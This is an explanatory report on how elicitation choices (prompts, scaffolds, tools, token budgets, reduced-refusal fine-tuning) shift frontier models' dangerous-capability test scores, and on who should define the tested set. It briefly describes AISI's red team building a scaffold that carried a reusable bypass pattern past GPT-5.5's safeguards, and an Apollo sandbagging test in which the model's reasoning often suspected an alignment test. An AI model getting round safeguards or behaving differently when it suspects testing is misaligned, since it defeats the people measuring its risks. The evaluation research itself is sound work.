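# Who decides which elicitation configurations count in dangerous-capability tests of frontier AI models

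## What an elicitation configuration is and why someone must choose the set

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether an AI model can do things that would cause serious harm if misused, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers and outside evaluators run these tests on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at the time) and use the results to judge what safeguards a model needs. Testers can't observe a capability directly, so they have to write instructions, connect the model to software, decide how long it may work and sometimes train it further. They call this work elicitation, and one complete set of these choices is a configuration.

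The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, keeps a suite of cybersecurity tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. For six of them, the estimate is more than eight hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results on these six for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes), GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt and failed at least one attempt at the sixth. When AISI lifted the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too.

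The model was the same in both cases, so GPT-5.5's score on the sixth task has no definite value until someone specifies the token limit and the other test settings. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) calls benchmark scores "protocol-dependent" for this reason.

### The five dimensions

Apart from the model version, a configuration has five dimensions: prompt, scaffold, tools, inference budget and fine-tuning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, has examples of most of them.

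The prompt is the text that tells the model what to do. In CVE-Bench, one of OpenAI's tests, a model must exploit flaws in web applications. The test has two kinds of prompt: a "zero-day" prompt, which gives only a general description of the task, and a "one-day" prompt, which also describes the flaw. OpenAI used the zero-day version, which is harder.

The scaffold, which many testers call a "harness", is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, retries and a working loop. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so on long tasks some scaffolds use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary so that the model can continue. The scaffold McFadyen and colleagues used compacted the record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens.

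Tools are what the model can use to act. For capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a program or machine to recover a hidden string, OpenAI supplied a Linux computer with common offensive security tools installed. On CVE-Bench, OpenAI withheld the applications' source code, so the model had to probe them from outside.

The inference budget is the tokens, attempts, time or money the model may use. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 sixteen attempts at each capture-the-flag exercise. It reports that AISI's pre-release tests of the model allowed 50 million tokens per attempt on narrow cyber tasks, twenty times the limit in the example above.

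Fine-tuning is further training of the model. In dangerous-capability tests, testers most often use it to stop the model from refusing, because a refusal looks like a failure in the score. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, found that a high refusal rate limited what it could conclude from one of its tests of GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) two checkpoints, or saved versions of the model: one representative of the launch version and one with reduced refusals. In part of its cyber testing, CAISI used the first and switched to the second when the model refused, so a single test can use two differently trained versions.

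Four prompts, three scaffolds, three tool sets, four budgets and two fine-tuning states give 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 288 configurations of one model. A fifth prompt would add 72 more.

Testing all 288 configurations on a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, the size of the suite McFadyen and colleagues analysed, would take 102,240 runs, with five runs of each task per configuration. Assuming that the token limit itself doesn't change how the model works, one long run also shows how far the model had got at every smaller limit, so a tester would need only 72 set-ups and 25,560 runs. At that suite's cap of 50 million tokens a run, testing one model could still take up to about 1.3 trillion tokens.

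The figure of 288 is also an oversimplification. The budget alone involves several choices, and McFadyen and colleagues treated separately the token limit, the number of answers a model may submit, and whether it learns that an answer was wrong. The dimensions also overlap. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on safety benchmarks with and without scaffolds. One scaffold split each question into parts for separate calls of the model and usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so changing the scaffold also changed the prompt.

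### Three kinds of claim

The configurations that matter depend on what the tester wants to conclude. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, separates three kinds of claim and describes the set-up each one needs.

A ceiling claim concerns the most a model can do under strong elicitation within a stated budget. It requires the strongest credible set-up, with the scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the scaffold used compaction, so a ceiling claim based on a scaffold without it would be too low. OpenAI adds that if the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, the tester has found only a lower bound. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI describes its own capability results as lower bounds, since more prompting or fine-tuning,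 longer runs or other scaffolds might draw out more.

A controlled comparison shows which of two models does better under the same conditions. The tester holds the tasks, scoring and budget constant, and uses either one shared scaffold or a small group of scaffolds chosen beforehand. OpenAI's example is METR, a nonprofit that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete. When METR enlarged its task suite and moved to new testing software, it reported the change and re-evaluated models under the new set-up. Otherwise, a difference between old and new scores might have come from the software.

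A claim of safeguard robustness means that a model's refusals, filters and monitors hold up against a particular type of attacker. To test it, testers must mount the strongest credible attack that such an attacker could manage, which may require a purpose-built scaffold. When testing GPT-5.5, AISI's red team, the staff who play the attacker, used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a scaffold that inserted a reusable bypass pattern into the conversation and carried it from one turn to the next.

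A set of configurations that suits one of these claims can mislead on another. For example, AISI chose its limit of 2.5 million tokens, along with a simple scaffold, for the sake of comparison. It wanted to track the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Without the limit, recent models succeed too often for AISI to calculate that length, so the generous budget that a ceiling claim needs would have ruined the comparison. But a reader who took the published figure as the most that GPT-5.5 can do would underestimate the model, as AISI warns.

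A checkpoint with reduced refusals likewise helps support a ceiling claim, but it can't test the released model's safeguards, because the refusals are part of those safeguards. Testers also can't always choose the largest budget, because, as OpenAI points out, a safeguard test with too much budget can overstate how likely or how severe an attack would be.

### From one configuration to a set

A tester can report results from many configurations instead of resting a conclusion on one. Behavioural scientists developed a way to do this for a similar problem in statistics, where researchers can analyse the same data in many defensible ways but usually publish only a few of the results. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposes reporting every "reasonable" analysis, meaning every one that fits the theory, is likely to be statistically valid and does not duplicate another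 in the set.

The method has three steps. First, the researcher lists every decision in the analysis and the reasonable options for each, forms all the combinations, and discards the invalid and redundant ones. Second, the researcher runs the remaining combinations and plots the results in order of size, with marks under each result showing the choices that produced it. This plot is the specification curve. Third, the researcher tests whether the results as a whole could have arisen if there were no real effect.

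Simonsohn and colleagues tried this on a published finding that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Five decisions, such as which storms to include and which type of regression to run, gave 1,728 reasonable analyses. The estimates ranged from one death fewer to twelve deaths more for a feminine name. Most analyses linked feminine names to more deaths, as the original study had predicted, but only 37 of those results were statistically significant. Finally, they shuffled the names among the storms, which removes any real link between name and deaths, and reran all 1,728 analyses on each shuffled set to see what curves chance alone produces.

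The same plot, with configurations in place of analyses, would show all 288 scores in order, and a reader could see at once whether the high ones share a budget or a scaffold. Simonsohn and colleagues gave little weight to a result that appears only under an odd combination of choices, which is sensible when testing whether an effect exists. That approach does not suit a ceiling claim, where one odd combination that works may be the only result that matters, because an attacker needs only one.

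Gringras has already used specification curves in AI safety testing. He listed 29 choices open to the researcher, varied three of them in a main curve of 18 specifications, and nine in a wider curve of 384. Most of the 29 choices concern the analysis, such as how to treat an answer that the scoring software can't read, and the benchmarks measured traits like bias and flattery of the user. But even in a study meant to be open about its choices, someone had to decide which three, and which nine, of the 29 to vary.

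A tester who reports many configurations instead of picking one still has to choose the set. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes this as a persistent governance problem for specification curves and for multiverse analysis, a closely related method, because someone must define "reasonable" in advance and prevent others from choosing selectively what to include.

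Their own experiment suggests how much instructions can shift results. They had AI agents analyse three datasets thousands of times under different instructions. Some agents were told that the hypothesis was implausible, while others were encouraged to look for results that supported it. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed between these two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and instructions still shifted the results among analyses that had passed an audit for soundness. If elicitation works similarly, checking that each configuration is reasonable on its own will not prevent a lopsided set.

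### The admissible set and the reported grid

Simonsohn and colleagues drew the possible analyses as nested circles. The outermost circle holds every analysis that anyone could run, perhaps infinitely many. The next holds the valid ones, and the one inside that holds the reasonable ones. A small dot at the centre represents what researchers usually publish.

Two of these boundaries matter most for capability tests. The admissible set is all the configurations that a rule or a decision-maker accepts as relevant to the claim. The reported grid is the configurations whose results the tester publishes. A ceiling claim is about the model's highest score in the admissible set, but readers see only its highest score in the reported grid. When the reported grid is part of the admissible set, the highest reported score can equal the highest admissible score or fall below it.

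The gap can arise even when the tester acts in good faith. Suppose three of the 288 configurations let a model finish a dangerous task, and the tester can run only 40. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest a random sample when the full set is too large, which works well for estimating the general shape of a curve. But a random sample of 40 would miss all three successful configurations about 64% of the time.

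Keeping the two boundaries apart also helps in a dispute. Competent researchers often disagree about which analyses are valid, or as Simonsohn and colleagues put it, "different researchers draw different circles". Two testers who publish different scores for the same model may have run different parts of a set that both accept, in which case they can settle the matter by running the rest. Or they may disagree about the set itself, for instance because only one of them thinks the relevant attacker can fine-tune a model. More runs won't resolve a disagreement about who the attacker is. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power, and so in the elicitation they can manage.

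Someone therefore has to draw each boundary, by some rule, and it need not be the same party for both. The main candidates are developers, independent evaluators, and regulators or standards bodies. Developers know their own models best, and OpenAI already sends evaluators guidance on maximum elicitation and asks them to include Codex as a floor, a configuration that every test should run whatever else it adds. Independent evaluators can set their own terms, as AISI does with a checklist of elicitation practices for its research teams. Regulators and standards bodies could write rules for everyone. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a voluntary forerunner of such rules for comment, the draft guidance *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which is addressed to both developers and outside evaluators.

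## How much the choice of configuration changes the measured result

The stakes of deciding which configurations count depend on how much a model's score changes when one setting changes. Researchers have measured this most carefully for the inference budget and the scaffold. Some changes moved scores by more than 40 percentage points and others by less than one. Most of the tests cover coding, mathematics or general assistance, and cybersecurity is the only dangerous capability tested.

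### Inference budget

The broadest measurements come from McFadyen and colleagues at AISI, who ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks: TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (clinical questions). All the models used the same simple ReAct scaffold, in which the model takes an action, reads the result and decides what to do next. The token limit per run ranged from 5 to 30 million, depending on the benchmark.

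The team also used earlier AISI results from two cyber tests. The token limit was 50 million for capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million for The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

In the main experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers in a run. In one condition it received the same neutral acknowledgement after every answer, and in the other it was told whether the answer was correct. Each model made five runs per task in each condition, except that the cyber tests had only the feedback condition. A task counted as solved once the model submitted a correct answer, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one.

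The table compares each score at the tested limit with the score at the largest budget that published tests of the same benchmark typically allow. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, as if the score had risen steadily between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Typical published budget (tokens) | Tested limit (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
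|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores barely rose, but the budget for that test increased by just 37%. Per tenfold increase in budget, they improved faster than scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain, because the team used only 12 of its problems and the gain has a margin of error of 11 points either way.

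McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether each curve had flattened by the time it reached the budget limit. They called the remaining growth weak if, over the last doubling of the budget, the score rose at a rate of less than one point per tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points per doubling.

By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten that AISI had tested on capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had levelled off at a low score, and Mythos Preview, the newest, at a high one. A flat curve can therefore mean that a model has reached the limit of its ability or that it has nearly finished the test.

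On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while later models mostly kept improving. A token limit that was generous for last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's. The team found that newer models did better mainly because they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably, and that they did not consistently need fewer tokens.

### Why the starting budget matters

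AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of this line of work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the software benchmarks TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. That is very different from the table, where the gains are 1.3 and 0.3 points.

The paper by McFadyen and colleagues reports a smaller gain than AISI's shorter account mainly because it starts from a larger token budget. Published tests on TerminalBench limit the time per task, to between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours, and those on SWE-Bench Pro limit the number of turns, to between 50 and 250. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits into tokens by checking how many their own runs had used at the same point. The limits came to about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The paper measures the gain from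 the top of each range, while AISI's shorter account starts near the bottom. Most of the improvement happened between those two starting points, so the paper's figure leaves it out.

AISI's percentages are also probably relative to the starting score, whereas the paper reports gains in points. The shorter account gives a rise of about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, but in the paper neither FrontierMath nor Humanity's Last Exam gained more than 12 points on average.

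The lowest token budget a tester reports affects what readers conclude, as does the highest. If a tester reported SWE-Bench Pro results at only 16 million and 30 million tokens, the model would appear to gain almost nothing from a larger budget. Adding a result at 1 million would show a steep rise followed by a plateau. The highest score would be the same, but readers could now see how few tokens an attacker needs to reach most of that score.

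Readers often can't place a published score on such a curve. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks, including papers, system cards and leaderboards. They found no stated token limit in 42 and no stated time limit in 47.

### Answers, feedback and separate runs

Two testers who allow the same number of tokens can still get different scores if one lets the model submit more answers or tells it whether each answer was right. On SWE-Bench Pro, the last 14 million tokens added 0.3 points, while letting the model submit more than one answer added 14.4 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, additional answers added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right.

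Only some attackers could realistically get this kind of feedback. Someone breaking into a server can see whether the attack worked, but a person following a model's advice in a laboratory may not find out for weeks.

The tester can also divide the tokens among several runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run using the full budget with ten runs using a tenth of it each, counting a task as solved if any of the ten solved it. Splitting the budget raised the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath the average rose by only 3 percentage points, and GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

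HealthBench gained the most from repeated runs, rising from 50% to 78%, although it was the benchmark where every model's score had levelled off within 16,000 tokens in a single run. For this comparison, a run counted as a success if it scored above the median of all runs. Someone who can recognise the best of ten answers would get much better results from the same model than the flat curve suggests.

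### Cyber time horizons

The token budget also changes estimates of how fast models are improving. AISI estimates that the strongest recent models have a time horizon (the length of task they complete 80% of the time) of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier used the smaller budget to estimate that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double about every 2.9 months.

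The 14-hour estimate is somewhat uncertain because it relies on extending a fitted curve beyond the longest task in AISI's suite, which takes 12 hours. The direction of the change is much more certain than its exact size. One model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, well within the suite's range of task lengths.

A plausible reason for the effect is that a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI looked at the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve each of 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and found that tasks that take people longer generally took models more tokens. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

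AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports the results that first led the institute to raise its token budgets. AISI and Irregular, a security company, each ran older and newer models on their private cyber tests with much larger token budgets than usual. Success rates rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, and newer models gained more than older ones. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens. AISI says it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely and couldn't fully separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model.

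At the limit of 50 million tokens, these runs cost AISI around $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60, which almost any attacker could afford. But an evaluator has to pay for many runs. At $10 each, the 25,560 runs needed for the 288 configurations in the earlier example would cost about $250,000 for one model on one suite.

### Scaffolds compared on the same questions

McFadyen and colleagues used a single scaffold in their main experiment, so their curves can't show how a different scaffold would have changed the results. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, varied the scaffold. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each.

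He compared three scaffolds. ReAct was the baseline. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the model plays three roles: one divides up the task, one carries out the parts and one reviews progress. In Planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The table gives the share of correct answers on the harder questions, excluding runs that a software fault stopped.

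| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

Starace's headline result is the largest gap, 28 points for Opus, but missing runs make it less certain. He completed 5,907 of 6,255 planned runs, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level were incomplete. Most of the missing runs were lost to an error in how the testing software read replies from Anthropic's web-fetching tool, mainly in the two planning scaffolds. Counting the failed runs as wrong answers shrinks the gap for Opus to 14 points. This understates the planning scaffolds' performance, since some of those runs would have succeeded, but excluding the failed runs could overstate it if the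 error was more common on hard questions.

The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so any comparison with ReAct mixes the effects of scaffold and tools. Among the planning scaffolds, which had identical tools, the difference was 1 point for Opus, 3 for Sonnet, 4 for GPT-5.5, 11 for Gemini and 26 for Haiku.

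Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but he reports the opposite for Anthropic's models on the harder questions, because Opus had the largest gap. But with the tools held equal, Opus has the smallest gap of the five models. The extra tools may explain a good part of its improvement, though his data can't settle the question.

The comparison with equal tools still shows that no scaffold was best for every model. Haiku did twice as well with Planner-Actor-Rater as with planner-then-executor, while Gemini did better with planner-then-executor. Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money, so the differences might be larger or smaller in normal use.

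### Evidence from leaderboards

Leaderboards cover far more models, but with less control. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a public project that tests AI agents on many benchmarks and records their accuracy and cost. The project usually runs both a scaffold built for the benchmark and a general-purpose one, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) highlights some of the largest gaps between scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent, a scaffold for software engineering, and 34% with the general-purpose one. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and OpenAI's smaller o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. Six leading models differed by only 4.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro when they all used the same standard scaffold.

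A scaffold that works well with one model can also work poorly with another. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested models on 39 tasks that involve reproducing a scientific paper's results from its code. With CORE-Agent, a scaffold made for this benchmark, Opus 4.6 solved every task and GPT-5.4 solved 51%. With OpenAI's own Codex, GPT-5.4 solved 95%.

The models also failed in different ways under different scaffolds. With CORE-Agent, the most common failure was computing the wrong quantity. With an open-source scaffold called OpenCode, models more often ran out of time, gave up or couldn't install the software they needed. Many of those OpenCode failures are weak evidence of whether the model understood the science.

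Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared costs using the leaderboard's data on 18 models. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy as the general-purpose one for about a hundredth of the price. If a tester sets the inference budget in dollars, a poor choice of scaffold can therefore have the same effect as cutting the budget by a factor of 100. After controlling for benchmark and price, they found that scaffolds accounted for more of the variation in performance than models did. They note that the result depends on their choice of general-purpose baseline scaffold, and that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

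*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different scaffolds at least rank models in the same order. It analysed 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks, nine of them from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and calculated how well the ranking under one scaffold carries over to another, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none. The values ranged from 0.15 to 0.85 across benchmarks.

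They also worked out what more tasks could do about this. Let M be the variance that comes from lasting differences between models, S the variance that comes from some models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and k the number of scaffolds tested. On a single benchmark with an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of the ranking can't exceed

M / (M + S/k).

If M and S are equal, the reliability of a test with one scaffold can't exceed 0.5, however many tasks it has. With four scaffolds, the limit rises to 0.8. A tester therefore can't make up for a narrow set of configurations by writing more tasks. In the leaderboard's data, even infinitely many tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.1. The estimates of S are rough, because most of the leaderboard's nine benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds.

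Hardy and colleagues focused on rankings, which matter most for controlled comparisons. The order of the models doesn't matter for a claim about a system's maximum capability. To find that maximum, Gundlach and colleagues suggest running several scaffolds and taking the best result.

### Where the configuration made little difference

Some well-designed comparisons found almost no effect. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether these commercial coding scaffolds, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned for their own models, beat the simpler ones that METR normally uses. Across many resamplings of the results, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold 50.7% of the time with Opus 4.5, and Codex beat the METR scaffold it was compared with 14.5% of the time with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

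Raising the token budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the time horizon. One possible explanation is that people use these products interactively, while METR's tasks have no human to answer questions. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present.

Some evidence suggests that scaffolds matter less as models improve on a given kind of task. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects coding results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that range from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds. For the later Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is 73.2% to 77.6%, but this combines two model versions and covers fewer scaffolds. The 44-point gap for GPT-5.4 in Nadgir and colleagues' tests also shows that a recent model can still do badly in the wrong scaffold.

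Letting a model reason for longer before each step has mixed effects. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 cases, and the higher setting did not improve accuracy in 21. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, found that more reasoning effort always lengthened coding runs across three scaffolds but was only weakly related to their success. On a set of competition mathematics problems, more reasoning effort raised the model's score from 25% to 66%.

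Weak experiments can't explain all the null results. METR's and AISI's tasks are both long and technical, yet a larger budget made a great difference on AISI's tasks and hardly any for one model on METR's. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. That fits the flat curve on HealthBench but doesn't explain METR's result, because a model can test software too. For now, a tester who finds that a dimension is unimportant on one suite can't safely assume the same on another.

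### Prompts, tools and fine-tuning

There is much less evidence for the other three dimensions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, tested one of OpenAI's open models with several prompts and sampling settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could produce with so few questions. Changing the scaffold on a coding benchmark changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model.

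Prompts can matter more on open-ended tasks, where a model has to decide how hard to try. In one such task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to work out a hidden judge's taste in poems from a limited number of scored samples. Adding general search advice and an assurance that high scores were possible to the prompt improved its results without using more samples. Results improved further with a scaffold that passed the work to a fresh copy of the model whenever it tried to stop, and the prompt and scaffold together roughly doubled the final score. Telling the model to keep working did not have the same effect, because it began to insist that its answer was already the best possible. For GPT-5.5, the assurance alone raised the score from 0.13 to 0.41.

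Very few experiments isolate the effect of tools. Starace's results mix tools with scaffolds, and Gundlach and colleagues found the leaderboard's data too coarse to separate the parts of a scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports an experiment in which another team separated them. Better tools added 3.3 points on a coding benchmark and long-term memory added 5.6, while a new system prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3. Those figures come from one automatically designed scaffold, so they may not hold for others.

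Settings that few people would count as elicitation can have effects of a similar size. Epoch AI found that the same open model scored differently depending on which company hosted it, partly because some hosts cut off long answers or returned errors. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between two ways of connecting to its model.

Fine-tuning is the largest gap in this evidence. McFadyen and colleagues, Starace, METR and the leaderboard studies did not further train the models they tested, so their results can't show how much a score would rise if an attacker retrained a model on a dangerous task. Testers who disagree about including a fine-tuned configuration have no equivalent of the token curves to consult. The results also provide little evidence about biological risk, because HealthBench tests clinical knowledge and not the work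 of making a pathogen.

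## The case for letting developers define the set

The case for letting developers define the set is that the company that trained a model usually knows which configurations suit it, and has versions of the model, computing power and early access that outsiders lack. In Nadgir and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 scored nearly twice as high with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold as with the other scaffold. An evaluator who had used only the other scaffold would have badly underestimated the model, and OpenAI was well placed to warn of this.

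Most of the argument comes from OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators and *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Both documents give reasons for relying on developers, but neither claims that developers alone should choose the configurations.

### What developers know and can do

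OpenAI's main example is compaction, which summarises earlier text during long tasks. Suppose a model is attacking a simulated company network and finds a password that it will need much later. Each command and its output lengthens the record, until it exceeds the amount of text the model can process at once. A scaffold without compaction must then end the run or drop the oldest text, which may include the password. With compaction, the summary can keep the password and the model can continue.

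Compaction summarizes a model's earlier work when its context window fills up. A tester who ran GPT-5.5 without it might conclude from failed runs that the model couldn't manage a long attack, when the runs failed because the scaffold had lost information the model needed. The developer knows whether it trained the model to work from such summaries and which tools the model used in training.

For similar reasons, the Frontier Model Forum advises staff who run capability tests to work closely with teams that do the later stages of training. Together they can distinguish easily fixed faults, such as a poor prompt or a broken tool, from limits that would also stop an attacker.

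This argument supports giving developers a large say and including the configurations they propose, but it is a weak reason to exclude those that others propose. Developers can tell others what they know, and compaction is no longer a secret, since the scaffold in McFadyen and colleagues' experiments already used it. Outsiders also find things for themselves. AISI's red team built its own scaffold for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI reports that the resulting attack worked on all the malicious cyber requests the company had supplied.

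Developers' control of the model itself is harder to replace. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers keep test-only versions of their models that refuse less often and sometimes have extra fine-tuning on the dangerous skill. They do this because even attackers with few resources can get around refusals with jailbreaks or basic fine-tuning. For a closed model, an outsider can test such a version only if the developer provides it, as OpenAI did for AISI and CAISI.

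The developer also holds the model's reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate reasoning, which can matter if a model might do badly on purpose. Apollo Research, a safety lab, put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so without the traces Apollo would have seen only reassuring answers. But according to OpenAI, the model's reasoning in 52% of those samples showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples.

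Developers can also more easily afford to test many configurations. Running the 288 in the earlier example would cost about $250,000 for one model on one suite, which is a lot for a nonprofit but little for a frontier developer. The first version of Anthropic's safety policy, from 2023, called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation. If that meant 1% of a $100 million training run, the budget would be $1 million, enough to run all 288 configurations about four times.

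Finally, developers can test saved versions of a model during training. Early testing matters because some risks exist before release, for instance if someone steals the model or if it takes harmful actions inside the company. However, the Frontier Model Forum warns that nobody can yet reliably predict how much a later version will differ. Once the release candidate exists, a detailed assessment takes between a few days and a couple of weeks. If an outside body had to agree on the configurations first, the discussion could use up much of that time.

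### What OpenAI asks of outside evaluators

OpenAI gives evaluators specific guidance on how to get the best performance from its models. It also asks capability testers to include in every test at least one run with Codex, an interface customers are likely to use, so that no test relies only on a stripped-down connection to the model.

A floor of this kind can't lower a ceiling claim. If S is the set of configurations an evaluator would have run anyway, then

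best score in (S plus Codex) ≥ best score in S.

How much the floor adds depends on the test. It would have added 44 points for an evaluator who had used only CORE-Agent with GPT-5.4. But in METR's tests of GPT-5, Codex showed no advantage over METR's own scaffold, so an evaluator who already used that scaffold might have gained little. OpenAI says a purpose-built scaffold for every task and system would be ideal but is impractical for now, and it doesn't present Codex as the best possible scaffold.

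The request names a scaffold but no minimum number of tokens or attempts and no fine-tuned version. An evaluator could therefore meet it with a small token limit, which AISI's results show can hide much of a model's ability on long cyber tasks. OpenAI's detailed guidance may fill these gaps, but the playbook doesn't reproduce it, so readers of an evaluator's results can't check whether the guidance left out a strong configuration. Some secrecy is reasonable because a complete recipe for eliciting dangerous capabilities would also help attackers.

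### What the safety frameworks say

The playbook is advice to others, but developers set the rules for their own tests in safety frameworks. These describe which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards and how the company will look for them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these frameworks and lists full elicitation, the intention to test models in ways that don't underestimate their capabilities, as a common element, though the details vary a good deal between policies.

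OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests that approximate everything the attacker in OpenAI's threat model (its account of who might cause harm and how) could get out of the AI model. Testers should use the most capable system settings, a version that almost never refuses the test tasks, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". They should also match the access that attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because scaffolds and methods keep improving.

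The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and recommends what to do. The CEO, or someone the CEO designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. The company's board can reverse the decision. The group also approves the threat models. Since the elicitation rule depends on the attacker in the threat model, a group appointed by OpenAI's leadership has already largely decided which configurations count.

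OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, repeats that one round of elicitation gives only a lower bound. It says OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts but doesn't promise to. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the older framework as its models approached the most serious thresholds.

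Anthropic has moved away from specific rules. In October 2024, it replaced the 1% figure with a general requirement to match the effort that attackers would make, because it found that specific methods can go out of date as research advances. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, has no clause on how to elicit capabilities. In it, Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case that a model is dangerous, and regular Risk Reports that include the results of capability tests.

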